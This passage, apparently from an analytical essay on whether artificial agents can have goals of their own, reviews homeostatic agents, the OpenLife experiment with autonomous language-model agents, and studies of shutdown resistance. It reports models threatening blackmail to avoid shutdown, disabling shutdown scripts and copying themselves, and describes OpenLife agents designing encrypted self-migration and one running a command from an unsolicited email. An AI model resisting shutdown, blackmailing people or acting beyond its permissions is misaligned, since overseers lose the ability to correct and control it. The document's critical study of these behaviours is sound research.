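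One line of research that they cite comes close to producing survival without a survival reward. The agents' designers told them to keep their future actions and situations as varied as possible. Death ends all variety, so the agents avoided it. They went straight to food when their energy was low and behaved unpredictably the rest of the time. This is what we would expect from the viability kernel, since survival restricts an agent's actions only near the kernel's edge. However, these agents stayed alive for the sake of variety, a criterion their designers chose. If running out of energy had no effect, they would have no reason to head for food.

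The evidence on care is too weak to support the proposal. In one experiment that Christov-Moore and colleagues describe, each of two agents had to keep its internal levels in balance to survive. An agent that could observe its partner's condition helped only when its own drive included the partner's departures from balance. They interpret this as extending the self to include another. But sharing a world and a risk of death wasn't enough to produce care, and the experimenters added the extra term to the drive.

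Designers would not have to program damage into a physical robot, because its joints wear out by themselves. So if the aim is to find goals that nobody chose, the proposal is more promising for robots than for simulations. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge its risk that an agent motivated to persist will resist shutdown. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share some of our priorities. The experiments they cite don't test these claims.

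### Six agents with a budget

A language model is a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict how text continues. Engineers can turn one into an agent by letting its output trigger actions, such as sending a message or running code. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six such agents internet access and a limited amount of money, but no assigned task. Their account covers about twelve weeks, ending in mid-June 2026.

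The language model retains nothing from one session to the next, so each agent's continuity depends on stored text. The agent's memory is a network of short statements linked by relations such as cause and time. Background programs condense this memory into files that describe who the agent is and how it should act. A timer starts a session at intervals, and the agent begins by reading these files, which it can also rewrite. The system deducts the cost of each model call from the budget, and Masumori and colleagues treat running out of money as death.

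They also gave the agents no numerical reward, because they thought a single score would bring back the fixed objective they were trying to avoid. Instead, a language model writes an assessment of what an agent has done. This removes one criterion that designers usually set. But the model's assessments depend on its training, so the companies that trained it have influenced them.

OpenLife runs on an open-source platform called OpenClaw, whose default instructions describe the agent as a personal assistant with "no independent goals". The instructions forbid it from pursuing self-preservation, replication, resources or power, and encourage it to stay silent unless someone addresses it. In late April, Masumori and colleagues removed these defaults and told the agents that they were artificial life, living in the real world. They also changed the labels "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and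 "Other" in the transcripts the agents read.

The agents then acted on their own initiative much more often. Masumori and colleagues counted a chat message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes. At first almost all messages were reactions to people or other agents, but after the change the spontaneous share rose steeply until it made up most of the messages. The researchers warn that they can't separate the effect of the new description from anything that emerged by itself, and that they also changed other parts of the system during the run.

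Some of the agents' actions concerned their own continuation. The first agent woke every five minutes and spent most of its daily budget waking overnight only to go back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, it named itself sami and rewrote its self-description as a greeting to the next self that would wake and read it. Another agent, liv, accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender. The agents later began to record how much they trusted each contact.

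The agents also developed a standard for when one of them counted as continuing to exist. An agent had to pass an authentication check without help, show an unbroken record of running on its own budget, and get signatures from established agents that recognized it as the same peer. A related procedure would let an encrypted copy of an agent move elsewhere once the group agreed that its host machine had died. If the agents came up with this themselves, nobody outside the group chose what counted as survival. But the models had learned from a great deal of human writing about identity and death, and the researchers had told them that they were alive.

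### What kept the agents running

Masumori and colleagues started with a fixed balance of $600, but no agent earned enough to keep going, so from 9 May they paid a basic income of $15 a day. The only earnings they report are $5 that a stranger paid in mid-June for a book of sami's essays. They call this amount negligible and say the agents still depend on outside money.

People also helped by creating accounts, repairing failures and making changes the agents requested, partly because websites require phone numbers and tests that exclude machines. A seventh agent, which was not meant to live for itself, changed code under human supervision. Masumori and colleagues regard this help as part of their method, since they wanted to find out what such agents need.

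The basic income is a rough version of the deletion test. Once it began, the agents no longer had to earn their survival. They wrote fewer messages, as one would expect under a daily limit, but the share that was spontaneous stayed high. This gives little sign that the threat of running out produced the activity. However, the researchers were also reworking the agents' memory and other modules, which could have affected the result. A better test would compare agents with and without a budget that could end them, and give half of each group the original assistant instructions.

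The cost of running the agents is real, unlike the forager's fuel, because someone has to pay for computing. But the researchers chose to make each agent cover that cost from its own account and to treat an empty account as death. An empty account doesn't by itself erase the agent's files or damage the language model, so a new payment could restart the agent where it stopped.

Masumori and colleagues describe the run as a proof of concept, not a controlled experiment, and do not claim to have created artificial life, full autonomy, or agents that have closure or are autopoietic. They note that the agents could find out about the project online and may have repeated its ideas. They saw no attempts to escape containment or seize resources, but they don't treat this as a guarantee of safety, because people could stop any agent at any time. They also found that a model that solves assigned problems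 well is much worse at finding the problems that bear on its own persistence.

| System | What its continuing consists in | Who wrote the condition that ends it | What happens if somebody deletes that condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Chemistry that rebuilds the cell | Nobody | There is no separate condition to delete |
| Simulated homeostatic learner | Internal levels that stay within limits | The designer, who chose the levels and limits | It runs on and still seeks its set points |
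| Robot that maximizes empowerment | Being able to affect what it later senses | Nobody wrote its breakdown, but the designer told it to avoid zero empowerment | Without that instruction, it can still break down but does nothing to prevent it |
| Simulated mortal agent | Staying out of states in which no action has any effect | The designer of the simulation | It carries on with no need for food or repair |
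| OpenLife agent | Calls to a language model, and files that carry its memory forward | The researchers, who set the budget and its meaning | It carries on for as long as somebody else pays |

### Staying on to finish a job

An agent can also protect itself without getting any of its goals from self-maintenance. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) traces this idea to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro. Omohundro argued that almost any efficient system with a goal will try to improve itself, protect the goal from changes, acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because doing so helps it achieve the goal. For example, a chess program that only aims to win has a reason to stay on until the end of the game. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the term "instrumental convergence" for the way very different goals lead to similar means.

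Here survival is a means to an existing goal. On the theory that self-maintenance is the source of goals, particular goals follow from the need to survive, such as the charging robot's need for its charger. Removing the assigned task should distinguish the two cases. Without photographs to move, there is no reason for the museum's program to restart after a crash. A bacterium has no assigned task to remove. OpenLife's agents are harder to classify, because saving money would have helped them continue their essays and music as well as stay in existence.

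Chin reviews several experiments in which language models acted to preserve themselves. Anthropic, an AI company, tested models from several developers in a simulated office. The models found emails showing that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair, and some threatened to reveal the affair. Palisade Research, an independent group, found that some models disabled a script that would have shut them down before they finished a set of math problems. OpenAI's o3 did this in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it had one. Apollo Research found that OpenAI's o1 sometimes tried to copy itself when it learned that it would be replaced.

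These experiments could show self-preservation as a means to a goal, because the models had an assigned goal or task that shutdown would interrupt. They could not show that self-maintenance gave the models their goals, because companies run the hardware and store the model's weights, and a model does nothing to renew either. Stopping one run also leaves the model available for others. The researchers had designed the situations to provoke such behaviour, often by removing every harmless alternative. According to Chin, Anthropic had not seen anything like the blackmail in ordinary use.

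Even the instrumental explanation is uncertain. Palisade suggested that training models to get correct answers in mathematics and coding may have taught them to work around obstacles. In that case, a model might disable a shutdown script because it was in the way, without reasoning about survival. Models also resisted shutdown more when Palisade told them they would never run again. Concern for the task alone doesn't explain this well, because shutdown would interrupt the mathematics problems either way. The models may have given some weight to continuing for its own sake, or they may have imitated how people write about death. In either case, survival would not be the source of their other goals.

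Training can also remove the behaviour. Chin reports that Anthropic trained a model on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI, which reduced its blackmail rate in one test from 65 to 19 per cent. Chin also reports that newer models have rates close to zero. The training did not change what keeps the model running, so the behaviour seems to have depended on what the model had learned.

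### Can a running program qualify at all?

Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that no program on today's computers can have goals of its own. In his view, a program always acts for someone else, who supplied its instructions, data and target. He includes language models, whose task of completing text is very general but still comes from outside.

Jaeger's claim about targets is too broad, because nobody set a target for the programs that copied themselves under random deletion. His argument about hardware is stronger. A cell makes the enzymes that read its genes, following instructions in those same genes. Computer designers keep software and hardware separate so that one machine can run many programs, and a program therefore never builds its processor. It also does no work to persist, since people can store it, erase it and reload it without affecting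 its performance.

Being storable can't disqualify a program, because clinics freeze human embryos for years and some later grow into people. The important difference is that a thawed embryo has to maintain itself, while an ordinary program doesn't maintain itself even when running. Jaeger accepts that researchers can reproduce self-producing dynamics in grid worlds like the Game of Life, and in systems whose operations rewrite their own rules. But he relies on arguments by Rosen and others that any such simulation of a living thing must be incomplete, and he thinks it would still lack the cell's unity of software and hardware.

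Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, make a narrower case, about language models as people now build them. They apply the 2009 conditions of agency:

- Individuality: a language model doesn't produce or sustain itself, and it isn't even clear whether "the system" is the text being processed, the mathematical operations or the hardware.
- Normativity: nothing in the model runs down if it acts badly, and its standard of error came from its training. It can often find a mistake when someone asks, but doesn't look for one unprompted.
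- Interactional asymmetry: the model only responds to prompts, though feeding its own output back to it makes it more of a source of what it does.

They conclude that language models are automata for conversation, like a library that talks, and that the memory and tools that turn one into an "agent" help only with interactional asymmetry. OpenLife fits this conclusion fairly well. Its agents wake on a timer whose interval they can change, so they depend less on prompts, but other people set the budget that determines when the agents end.

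Defenders of artificial life start from the view that life depends on how something is organized, whatever it is made of. Masumori and colleagues take this view from the theory of autopoiesis. Di Paolo and Iizuka add that a system might generate its own identity at the level of behaviour or social interaction, so an autonomous machine may not have to produce its own body. They don't count every simulation as autonomous, because a model can help explain autonomy without being autonomous itself. Barandiaran and Almendros also accept that a web of habits can have an identity of its own, so their objection to language models doesn't apply to every possible computed system.

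A defender could say that OpenLife's agents have the beginnings of such a web. Actions that recur across episodes can enter an agent's policy file, which makes them more likely to recur. But a line in a file doesn't weaken with disuse, as a habit does. OpenLife prunes and re-weights its agents' memories using a program its designers wrote. Without that program, the memories would last as long as the disk.

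A better case for the defenders would be a program that really had to maintain itself. Suppose an engineer puts three copies of a program on memory chips that randomly corrupt a little of what they store. Each copy checks the other two and repairs any errors it finds. If they stopped, all three would soon be unreadable. That failure would come from the physics of the chips, not from anything written into the program. The copies also renew one another much as the parts of the toy cell do. Jaeger could object that they don't renew the chips, but bacteria also rely on things they didn't make.

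The engineer could still remove the danger by fitting better chips, and the copies would then last without doing anything. Even on the bad chips, their self-maintenance would support only the norm of keeping the code intact. If the same code also sorted photographs, the copies would preserve that function too, but the engineer would still have chosen the goal of sorting photographs.
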